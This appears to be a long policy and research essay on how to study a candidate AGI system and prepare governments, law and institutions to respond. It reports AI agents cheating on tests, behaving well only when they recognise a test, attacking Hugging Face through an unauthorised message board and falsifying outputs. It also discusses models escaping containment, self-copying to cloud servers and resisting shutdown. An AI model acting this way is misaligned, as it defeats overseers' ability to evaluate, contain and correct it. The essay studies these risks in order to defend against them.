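The most striking claims since the launch have been in mathematics. They are easily credited to the wrong system, but Astra does have results of its own. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240. OpenAI says that Astra helped reduce it to 186 and also improved a result about unusually large gaps between primes. The company published both proofs, so other mathematicians can check them.

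Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is to prove whether solutions to the equations describing fluid flow always stay smooth or can break down. As the AGI Society points out, a different internal model, more capable than Astra, produced the proof. Astra formalised it, translating it into a form that a computer can check.

Counting the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI means adding together the abilities of two systems. By the same method, a chess program and a translation program would count as one system that can play chess and translate. Marcus avoided this mistake by forecasting that no *single* system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, as quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*. The formalisation can fairly be credited to Astra, but one proof does not show that it can formalise arbitrary proofs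 from the mathematical literature, which is one of Marcus's tasks.

The Navier-Stokes proof was still awaiting independent scrutiny when the society published its comparison. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the rest could contain errors. Even when a computer verifies a proof, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

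In November an Anthropic researcher said he had used the company's Claude model to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anews reported the claim, along with a post by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that "superintelligence is arriving", but did not mention any outside check of the proof. Until mathematicians confirm the proof, it remains a developer's claim. If it is correct, it will be evidence about Claude, not Astra, and anyone judging Claude's ability would still need to know which steps came from the model and which from the researcher.

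## Studying a system that may be AGI

Even a well-supported finding that a system is AGI would leave most of its behaviour unexplained. Tests measure what it does over a few hours on tasks that evaluators chose. An employer or a government would want to know whether its abilities carry over to unfamiliar work, what it learns over months, what aims it pursues, how it acts among thousands of copies of itself, and whether it has experiences. The answers could also overturn the finding. In *Cogito Machina*, a philosophy project on whether AGI is emerging, Hattiangadi criticises many benchmarks as too shallow to tell AGI from mimicry.

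### Machine behaviour

In *Machine behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2019, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed studying AI systems much as biologists study animals, by experiment and by observation in the places where people use them. They borrowed four questions from the biologist Niko Tinbergen. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the questions would be:

- *Mechanism.* What happens inside the model when it cheats?
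- *Development.* Which part of its training taught it to cheat?
- *Function.* What does cheating achieve, such as a higher score?
- *Evolution.* Why did the habit spread from earlier models? Perhaps developers kept building on whichever model scored highest.

Rahwan and colleagues also wanted separate studies of single machines, groups of machines, and people and machines together. Test batteries usually cover only single machines.

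AI researchers have a major advantage over biologists because they can start a hundred copies of a model from exactly the same state, change one detail in fifty of them, and attribute any consistent difference between the two groups to that detail.

### Transfer and learning over time

To measure transfer, researchers can let some copies practise one task and then give a different task to both the practised copies and fresh ones. The benefit of practice is

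saving = 1 − (moves after practice ÷ moves without practice)

If copies of the model that have practised one task need 60 moves on a second task and fresh copies need 100, practice has cut the number of moves by 40 per cent. Researchers then repeat the experiment with pairs of tasks that have less and less in common, such as managing a shop's stock and planning a hospital's rota. The experiment only requires running the model, but researchers should also search its training data for the second task, because practice helps little if the model has already learned that task.

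Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost perfectly on one ARC-AGI-3 game and zero on another with the same harness, which shows how narrow a success can be. Nobody compared copies of the model that had practised with fresh ones, so the results don't show whether it had learned anything it could reuse.

Learning over time is harder to study because using a current language model does not change its weights, the numbers set during training. Anything it learns while working has to be stored in its context or its notes. Researchers could give several copies the same simulated job for months and regularly set tasks that depend on earlier lessons. They would let one group keep its notes, delete another group's, and put mistakes into a third group's to see whether the copies notice. This requires complete logs and a promise from the developer not to replace the model halfway through.

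The comparison between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses was a small version of this experiment, and GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it could keep only its own notes. However, the games are short, and a system that does well in them may still repeat the same mistake week after week.

### Looking inside the model

Behavioural experiments reveal little about how a system reaches its answers. To study this, researchers need the model's weights so that they can read and change its internal state as it works. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its hypothesis comes from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which the brain runs many specialised processes without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that those processes can all read.

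A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every chunk of text. Gurnee and colleagues translate these numbers into words with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change in the list at a middle layer, h, would affect the final list, f, at the same point in the text and at every later point. They then average the result over 1,000 texts:

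J = average of (∂f ÷ ∂h)

Multiplying the current list by J and then applying the model's normal output step ranks the words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. The averaging removes connections that hold in only one text.

While the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. When the researchers replaced "ant" with "spider" in the model's internal representations during a question about legs, the model answered 8 instead of 6. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" as it read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave the franc as the old currency, but it went on writing in Spanish. So the model used the same stored concept for several kinds of reasoning but did not depend on it for routine writing. When the researchers suppressed the whole set of these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex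 reasoning.

An earlier version of the model, from before it was trained as an assistant, already had a workspace that held facts about the user. After that training, the workspace also held the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, while the model was still reading the user's message.

Anthropic was studying its own product, so replication by an outsider matters. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection that Anthropic commissioned, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports the same core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He is convinced that models store intermediate steps in this way, but less sure of the finer details. He expects the lens to miss some important concepts and to report others that are not there. For example, it looks for single items in the model's vocabulary, so it may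 miss "sheepdog" if the model splits that word in two.

### Aims across situations

For this research, a system has an aim if its behaviour tends towards the same result in many different circumstances. An assistant that always finishes its work may be disposed to help the user or to get a high rating, and ordinary tasks will not show which. Researchers have to create situations in which the two dispositions would lead to different behaviour, for example by letting the assistant earn a high rating with work that looks good but is useless. They can then vary the stakes, the instructions and whether anyone appears to be watching.

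These results too can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the workspace during some safety tests. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. Removing part of a model's internal state can also disrupt it in other ways, so a careful study would remove unrelated concepts of similar strength from other copies of the model and compare the results.

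It also helps to test the lens on models whose aims are already known. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". Evaluators would need a candidate system's weights for this work, and records of its ordinary use to compare with the tests. Earlier versions of the system would show when an aim first appeared, and training records might show why.

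### Many copies together

Copies of a model can do things as a group that no single copy does. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models.

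The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions with the company beforehand, including which models took part, what reasons the agents gave and whether they hid their actions. Their main sources were a message board that the agents had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators reconstructed how plans had spread by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

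OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. These could not be used to estimate how common the behaviour was, because they left out agents that saw the board and did nothing wrong. OpenAI later added every transcript it could find from an agent that had used the board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that their data covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If investigators can trace 98 of the messages, for example, the true share could easily be anywhere from 93 to 99 per cent.

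Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted an attacker's own account of what it was doing. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 per cent of the attackers used. A later investigation could use another developer's model and have people reread a random sample of the transcripts.

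About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attackers were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Nearly all the agents active on the board at the time of the attack took part, so the other 500 did not necessarily refuse. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. At least one passed a file of its research to a later agent, so a group can accumulate knowledge even when its members forget. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified outputs, all apparently from small trials.

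Between 30 and 40 per cent of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, which pushed agents towards cheating. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so the investigators could not run it again to check whether a group given only solvable tasks would also have cheated. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR wants future investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

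OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they mention. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, still found the terms far too restrictive and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that US accident investigators have.

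### Could it have experiences?

Researchers can make progress on this question without first explaining why anything is conscious. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a survey of the field, assumes that methods from cognitive science can already narrow the range of plausible answers.

Asking the system is the least useful of these methods. Human writing is full of claims to be conscious, so a model trained on it will tend to make them too. Companies then train their models to deny being conscious. *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes an experiment using something like an internal lie detector, in which models seemed to be truthful when they claimed to be conscious and lying when they denied it. The post notes that this result could still come from imitating human text.

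Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors proposed looking for indicators of consciousness instead. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) summarises the approach. It assumes computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of. According to Scientific American, the researchers took six neuroscientific theories and listed the features that each associates with consciousness. Evaluators then examine an AI system for those features. A system with more of them is a stronger candidate, but no set number of features qualifies it as conscious.

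*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, presents the latest version of the method. Eight of its authors then addressed imitation in *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026). Training on human text can reproduce the outward signs of experience without whatever causes them in people, which is a good reason to examine a model's internal workings.

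The workspace study provides a worked example. In their commentary on it, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long list four conditions that global workspace theory sets, and discuss how far the findings meet them:

| Condition | Evidence from the workspace study |
|---|---|
| Specialised modules work in parallel | No evidence of clearly separate modules |
| The workspace has limited capacity | Few concepts are active at once, though the lens may miss some |
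| Every module receives its contents | The contents influence many later calculations, which is not quite the same |
| Present contents affect what enters next | Earlier steps of reasoning shape later ones, but nobody knows how information enters |

They call the study the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of internal analysis so far. They are still very uncertain whether the models experience anything, because having information available for reasoning and report may not be the same as feeling something.

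Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of global workspace theory, hold that being conscious of something just is having it in the workspace. Even so, they urge caution about comparing Claude with people, since it has no body, no lasting memory of events and no activity of its own between prompts. They suggest giving models the tests that doctors use on unresponsive patients. In one test, a listener repeatedly hears the sequence AAAAB. An unconscious brain still registers the B as a change from the As, but only a conscious brain learns to expect it.

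The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots on the hunt for markers of consciousness* argues that the same effect in an AI system would be little or no evidence, because a sign that works in human adults may not work in something so different. This objection is convincing for this test, because developers train language models to predict sequences.

A broader version of the objection applies to every indicator, because neuroscientists developed their theories by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, who all have living brains and bodies. If experience requires life, the theories could be right about people but wrong about machines. Observing a machine's behaviour or architecture could not settle this, since we would expect the same observations whether or not experience requires life. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduced a small part of the workspace study, likewise concludes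 that the result shows neither that Claude has experiences nor that it lacks them.

The indicators can still change how likely experience seems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a workspace is enough for experience, whatever the system is made of. If a study raises their estimate that a model has a workspace from 10 to 70 per cent, their estimate that it has experience by this route rises from 2 to 14 per cent. Someone who is certain that only living things can feel would not change their estimate.

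It would also matter whether any experiences were pleasant or unpleasant. When researchers made Claude continue from an answer it did not prefer, the word "BUT" appeared in its workspace, although it raised no objection in its reply. This may be a sign of conflict, but Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that thinking of something as bad does not itself feel bad.

### A one-year study plan

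The plan below is for one candidate system that has passed a third-party evaluator's tests. Its numbers are illustrative. Before the study begins, the researchers should publish their questions and what each possible result would mean.

| Months | Question | Work | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this the system that passed? | Repeat part of the battery and check that the logs are complete | Exact model and its test records |
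| 2–3 | Do its abilities transfer? | 30 pairs of tasks, with 50 practised and 50 fresh copies for each | Many runs, searchable training data |
| 2–10 | What does it learn over time? | Simulated jobs, with notes kept, deleted or altered | Unchanged model, logs and notes |
| 4–6 | What aims does it show? | 20 situations in ten versions each, with and without signs of a test | Weights, training records, records of ordinary use, earlier versions |
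| 4–11 | Might it have experiences? | Two teams assess the indicators separately | Weights, the version before assistant training, records of how the developer trained it to describe itself |
| 7–9 | How do copies act together? | Groups of 2, then 10, then 50 | Every message, action and reasoning log |
| 12 | Do the results hold? | An outside team repeats the most important experiments | All of the above |

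Testing whether the system's abilities transfer to new tasks comes early, because a poor result could overturn the verdict that it is AGI before anyone spends a year studying it. Research on groups of copies comes after research on the system's aims, because it would be reckless to run many copies of a system with dangerous aims. Groups also become complicated quickly as they grow, since any two copies could exchange messages and 50 copies form 1,225 pairs.

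Until common containment standards exist, researchers should keep the system away from the open internet, real accounts and real targets. Someone outside the team should test these barriers first, because the agents in OpenAI's hacking test were supposed to be isolated from each other and were not. The researchers should keep logs on a separate machine that the system cannot alter, and a person should be able to stop every copy of the system at once.

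The stopping rules are:

1. *Escape or tampering.* All work stops if the system reaches an outside computer or changes a log. It resumes only after independent reviewers have found the cause.
2. *Hidden communication.* Group experiments stop if copies communicate through a channel that the researchers did not provide.
3. *Possible suffering.* An experiment stops if several independent signs suggest distress, and an ethics panel decides whether the question justifies continuing. Any change in the system's legal status is a separate decision for public institutions.
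4. *Failed transfer.* If practice brings a clear saving in fewer than 10 of the 30 pairs, the researchers send the AGI verdict back to the panel that issued it.
5. *Enough data.* Each experiment ends after the planned number of runs, whether or not anyone likes the result.
6. *Loss of access.* If the developer changes or withdraws the model, the researchers stop and publish what they have, with a list of the questions they could not answer.

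## Preparing institutions to respond and to interact

The one-year study can begin only if the developer keeps the model unchanged, outsiders get access to it, and someone can stop a release that looks dangerous. At present these conditions depend mostly on the developer's goodwill. A post-detection protocol would settle them in advance, just as SETI's declaration sets out beforehand how to respond to a signal.

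### A protocol for the first weeks

The protocol below would start when a developer claims AGI, when a system reaches an agreed trigger, or when a panel accepts an outsider's request for a review. No government or company has adopted it as a whole. Each step is marked as either a proposal or partly covered by law or current practice.

1. *Preserve the evidence (proposal).* The developer saves the exact model, its harness and its logs, and gives a third-party evaluator a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so the evaluator can later check that nobody has altered the file without ever holding a copy. A contract or a new law would have to require this. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models, but METR's investigators could not rerun the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

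2. *Restrict the system's access (partly law in the EU, voluntary in the US).* The developer disconnects the system from the internet, stops making copies and limits its use to a small team. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk, and can fine one that refuses. The power is aimed at models on the market, so it may be little help with a model that a company uses only internally.

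3. *Call in outside checkers (mostly voluntary).* An independent panel repeats the developer's tests with hidden questions. METR and similar evaluators now work by agreement with developers. Six companies accepted outside reviews in a White House accord of 29 September 2026, but the accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and Congress could give an American agency the same power.

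4. *Notify governments (partly law).* The developer tells its own government, which tells others. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU requires reports of serious incidents too. These laws concern harm and danger, so a developer that built a harmless AGI would not have to tell anyone.

5. *Publish (proposal).* The panel publishes its reasons within 30 days of its verdict. If the claim fails, the developer publicly withdraws it. No law requires either.

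6. *Decide on wider use (proposal).* A regulator lets the developer release the system in stages, for example to 1,000 users, then 100,000, then everyone, with a review before each increase. In the US the developer makes this decision today, and a regulator would need a new law to take it over.

If a system is dangerous, for example because it can break into other companies' computers, the developer should tell the government the day it finds out, before anyone has settled whether the system is AGI. Restrictions on a candidate system should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the regulator publishes reasons for renewing them. Without a time limit, one mistaken claim that a system is AGI could keep a useful product off the market for years, and developers would have a strong reason never to report a candidate.

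### Two ways to plan for a crisis

The protocol is designed for a cooperative developer and a system that stays where it is. Governments also need plans for worse cases, and a plan for one danger can increase another. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), the defence researcher Jim Mitre points out that a crash programme to build AGI first might push China into a race, and that a moratorium meant to keep AI under control might let China get ahead.

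Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a paper first written for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, proposes an emergency system with three parts:

- *Detection.* Developers register every large training run with the government. A small official team watches for danger, with help from inspections, a direct line to the companies and legal protection for whistleblowers.
- *Alarm.* If the risk passes a level set in advance, the team activates the emergency plan.
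- *Response.* Officials tell the developer or its cloud provider to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

The government would hold a drill every few months. Officials might imagine that a new kind of prompt lets ChatGPT users launch serious cyberattacks, then work with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes and time how long the shutdown takes. They would quickly learn whether they had the right phone numbers, although even a short interruption could harm people relying on the service.

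Miotti calls this a "kill switch", but it could not recall a model whose weights anyone can download. Another objection is that it would stop only developers in countries that have one. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said in October that there was "no magical kill switch" that would stop America's adversaries from advancing too (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). This is a good argument against expecting one country to halt AI progress, but a government could still need to stop a particular model that was attacking hospitals. Miotti proposes a treaty and a single international AGI project to address the wider problem, but these are far harder to achieve than drills.

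Miotti's plan also depends on noticing the right danger. The UK ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to argue that governments should work out what they would need to be able to do in many different AI crises, instead of trying to predict which one will happen.

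In one method, planners begin with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. This keeps them from collecting many versions of the same threat, as happened in an earlier American planning exercise, where 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

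They then list what a government might have to do, and rate each capability in each scenario. They judge whether it is relevant, whether the government can improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate how much it would help and how much harm it would do, each on a scale from 1 to 3.

One scenario they mention but do not work through is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Suppose it does so at midnight on Monday. The developer notices the outgoing data at six in the morning, and by Tuesday there are copies with cloud companies in two countries. These are illustrative ratings for four things the government might do:

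| Capability | Help | Harm | Would the response fail without it? | Can the government improvise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make cloud companies shut down the copies | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Put one agency in charge | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Act together with the other country | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Take the developer's public chatbot offline | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |

Without preparation, the government can only take the chatbot offline, which is nearly useless because the escaped model was never released. The government also cannot act until it knows about the escape, and California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would have become 32 by then.

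Planners can now apply whichever rule suits their government. If they want every capability that helps at least somewhat without severe harm, they should prepare the first three. If they want only a decisive capability, they should prepare the shutdown power. If they insist on low harm, they should choose a lead agency and an agreement with the other country. They would then repeat this for every scenario and count how often each capability met the rule.

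In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found that bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive measures. Bringing institutions together was decisive in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for cutting off access to deployed models. Loss of control was the hardest crisis to improvise for. In 62 per cent of the combinations the researchers rated for it, a government would need a capability it could not produce in time, compared with 36 per cent for cyberattacks.

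These figures are tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They say the method does not specify when to act, so a government would still need triggers. For now, the method is mainly useful for exposing gaps, which a planning team could do in an afternoon with a single scenario.

### What governments have prepared

The clearest official order to prepare for AGI comes from the U.S. Congress. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee must write a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, forecast the technologies that could lead there, study what rival countries are doing, and consider how commanders could override such a system. It must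 report by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of that year. The section does not define AGI.

It is unclear how much the committee has done. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that it existed, though the Pentagon did not have to announce it. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only quarterly meetings, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will pass the work to junior officials, who may produce a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the difficult decisions for later.

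Some members of Congress have continued to press the Pentagon. In a letter published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks stressed the committee's importance for competition with China and asked for a briefing within 60 days. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would make AGI preparedness a standing duty of the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and that duty could outlast the committee.

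The White House has a separate task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force has 120 days to advise the president, and that its charter includes the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would strengthen the fourth step of the protocol.

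The EU has a more developed legal procedure. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the EU. The panel must give its facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model or require restrictions. The panel does not have to show that the model is AGI, so a dispute over the definition of AGI would not delay an alert. However, the Commission decides whether to act on an alert, and the experts may know little about a model that its developer has kept secret.

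On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026, relaying Reuters). The body would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry, eventually public, of serious security incidents. Developers would at first keep leading models "air-gapped", or physically disconnected from outside networks, and accept independent oversight.

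After several incidents in which models had escaped poorly isolated tests, the scientists argued that voluntary promises were not enough. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act may give the Commission the legal powers it needs inside the EU, but it would not give other countries a common containment standard or a shared record of failures. The scientists' proposal also has a problem, because an air-gapped model cannot do most of the online work that customers want, and someone must decide when to connect it.

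The main international step is an AI incident channel between the United States and China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the agreement in September. The Hugging Face attack shows why one is needed. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power station on their own, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. One researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was not deliberate.

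By mid-November the public still did not know what would count as an incident or who would answer at each end. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

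A channel can also fail when the two countries need it most. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to restore it until November 2023 (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). Regular use might make an AI channel harder to give up, as the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) suggests. Officials could start with a monthly test call and an exchange of reports on minor incidents.

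### Contracts and liability

If an AGI stays in use for years, people will have to deal with it under ordinary law. Most of that law treats AI as a tool. In nearly every US state, software can form a contract on its user's behalf even if no person reviews it. If your AI agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of 100, you may have to pay for them, as you would if you had typed the wrong number yourself.

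Companies have tried to escape this responsibility. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information about a refund, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. Holding the company responsible makes sense for a simple chatbot, because the company can check what the chatbot tells customers and the chatbot has no money.

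AGI makes it harder to decide who should pay for harm caused by an AI system. Suppose a system learns on the job for a year and then makes a ruinous trade that neither its developer nor its user could have predicted. The two may dispute whether the loss came from the system's design or from what it learned from the user. New EU product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, treat software as a product and can hold its maker responsible for defects without proof of carelessness, but the injured person still has to show that there was a defect. Lawmakers could avoid some of these disputes by requiring whoever operates a highly autonomous system to carry insurance, as car owners do.

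### Should an AI have rights?

A different approach is to give the system some legal standing of its own, so that it could own property and sue or be sued. This would not require anyone to believe that the system has feelings, since companies can already do these things and feel nothing.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that limited rights for AGI would make people safer. They imagine an AGI whose goals conflict with ours. People could shut it down or retrain it, and it could fight back. Here are some made-up payoffs, with the people's first:

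| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings a payoff of 5 instead of 3, and if the other side attacks, attacking brings 1 instead of 0. Both therefore attack and get 1, although both would get 3 if they stayed peaceful. A promise not to shut the AI down would change little, because people would still gain by breaking the promise and the AI would know that.

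Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGI the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then sell its work and use the proceeds for its own goals. If trade raised each side's payoff from peace to 8, while attacking a peaceful partner brought only 5, neither side would want to strike first. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by fighting, so peace would still depend on each side trusting the other not to attack.

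The argument is weaker if AI systems become much more capable than people. Economists have long known that a less productive partner can still gain from trade, but this shows only that trading is better than not trading. If an AI could take everything people own at little risk, its payoff from attacking might rise from 5 to 20. Giving AIs property rights could make this happen sooner, because an AI that earned money quickly could buy more computers and political influence.

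Legal personality for AI systems could also help companies avoid liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017. A firm could put a risky business in the name of an AI with no money, leaving victims with nobody who could pay damages. Copying creates another problem, because if one copy of an AI signs a contract and another spends the money, it is unclear which one a court should punish. Utah and Idaho have already barred legal personhood for AI.

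Lawmakers could first test contract rights for AI systems on a small scale, with a spending limit, compulsory insurance and a named human sponsor who pays if the AI cannot. These conditions would address much of Bryson and colleagues' objection, but they would make the AI less independent than Salib and Goldstein's argument requires.

An AI might also have moral claims if it has experiences. The indicators of consciousness cannot yet settle whether it does, so it makes sense to begin with protections that would do little harm if they proved unnecessary. One is to keep a retired model's weights, since storing them is cheap and deleting them is irreversible. Anthropic has also let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. Giving AIs the right to vote would be a far bigger step, because anyone who could make a million copies of an AI could create a million voters.

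### Institutions made up of AI agents

Rules for a single system may not work for thousands of them, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that researchers should study the rules under which agents work together as well as the agents themselves. He proposes seven principles, based on research into how human communities share resources and check knowledge, and uses scientific publishing as his main example:

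| Principle | A rule for AI agents that do science | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Share the work | Whoever runs an agent must earn the right to submit papers by having it review others | Agents write superficial reviews |
| Keep authority accountable | Editors need a good record, and authors can appeal | Established editors become too powerful |
| Separate different jobs | Reviewers judge whether a result is sound, and others judge whether it matters | The two groups coordinate badly |
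| Protect independent views | Reviewers based on different models give opinions before seeing anyone else's | Different models still make the same mistakes |
| Reward criticism | Agents earn credit for repeating experiments and finding errors | Agents raise pointless objections |
| Let people set the goals | People choose the problems, and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue whatever is easiest to measure |
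| Keep revising the rules | People compare different rules and change those that fail | Agents develop informal ways around them |

Human institutions rely on things that agents may lack, such as a lasting reputation. A scientist who writes careless reviews can lose hers, but an operator can replace a discredited agent with a fresh copy. Törnberg would therefore hold the person or organisation running the agent responsible, and record which model did the work.

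He proposes experiments to test whether the principles work. Researchers would give groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources, and change only the rules. Such a comparison is almost impossible with human societies, which also differ in their people and history.

An experiment could have 40 groups of 50 agents review the same papers, in which researchers have planted 20 errors. Half of the groups would have to review before they could publish, and the other half would review only if they chose to. Within each half, some groups would form their opinions privately and others would share them from the start. If compulsory reviewing caught 15 errors with private opinions but only 9 with shared ones, its benefit would depend on how opinions are formed, which a study of either rule alone would miss.

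Törnberg would separately measure what the groups of agents achieve and whether they keep to the goals people gave them, because a group could find every planted error and also set up a secret message board. Researchers should therefore watch for informal habits and try to provoke bad behaviour, for example by hiding instructions to the reviewers in a paper. These experiments can show whether agents obey a goal but not, as Törnberg says, whether the goal is legitimate.

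Törnberg's own journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, applies the first five principles and publishes a log of its activities and decisions. He declares his interest in the journal, which is a non-profit experiment. Rules that work there may fail with the next generation of models, so researchers would have to repeat the experiments as models change.

### Preparations that do not need a verdict

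Hugging Face needed to stop an attack, whether or not the agents behind it were AGI. Much of the preparation for AGI is useful for the same reason. A government can begin with the following:

- *Name who is in charge.* Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis, and checking which companies and foreign regulators would help. This costs little. Governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, when they already needed them.
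- *Require prompt reports and preserved evidence.* Investigators need the model and its logs after any serious incident.
- *Set containment standards.* Developers should meet them before they test hacking skills, even in a narrow system.
- *Hold drills.* Officials should practise shutting down rented computers as well as public chatbots.
- *Keep the US-China channel working.* It could prevent a war over an accident, or over a false rumour that one side has AGI.
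- *Make someone financially responsible.* Victims of an autonomous system should know whom to sue.

Legal personhood would be hard to revoke once AI systems owned property and had signed contracts. Before granting it, lawmakers would need to know whether a system keeps its agreements, whether its copies can be held responsible for one another's actions, and whether it can be harmed. Determining whether the system is AGI would not answer these questions.

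## Funding and governing a research programme

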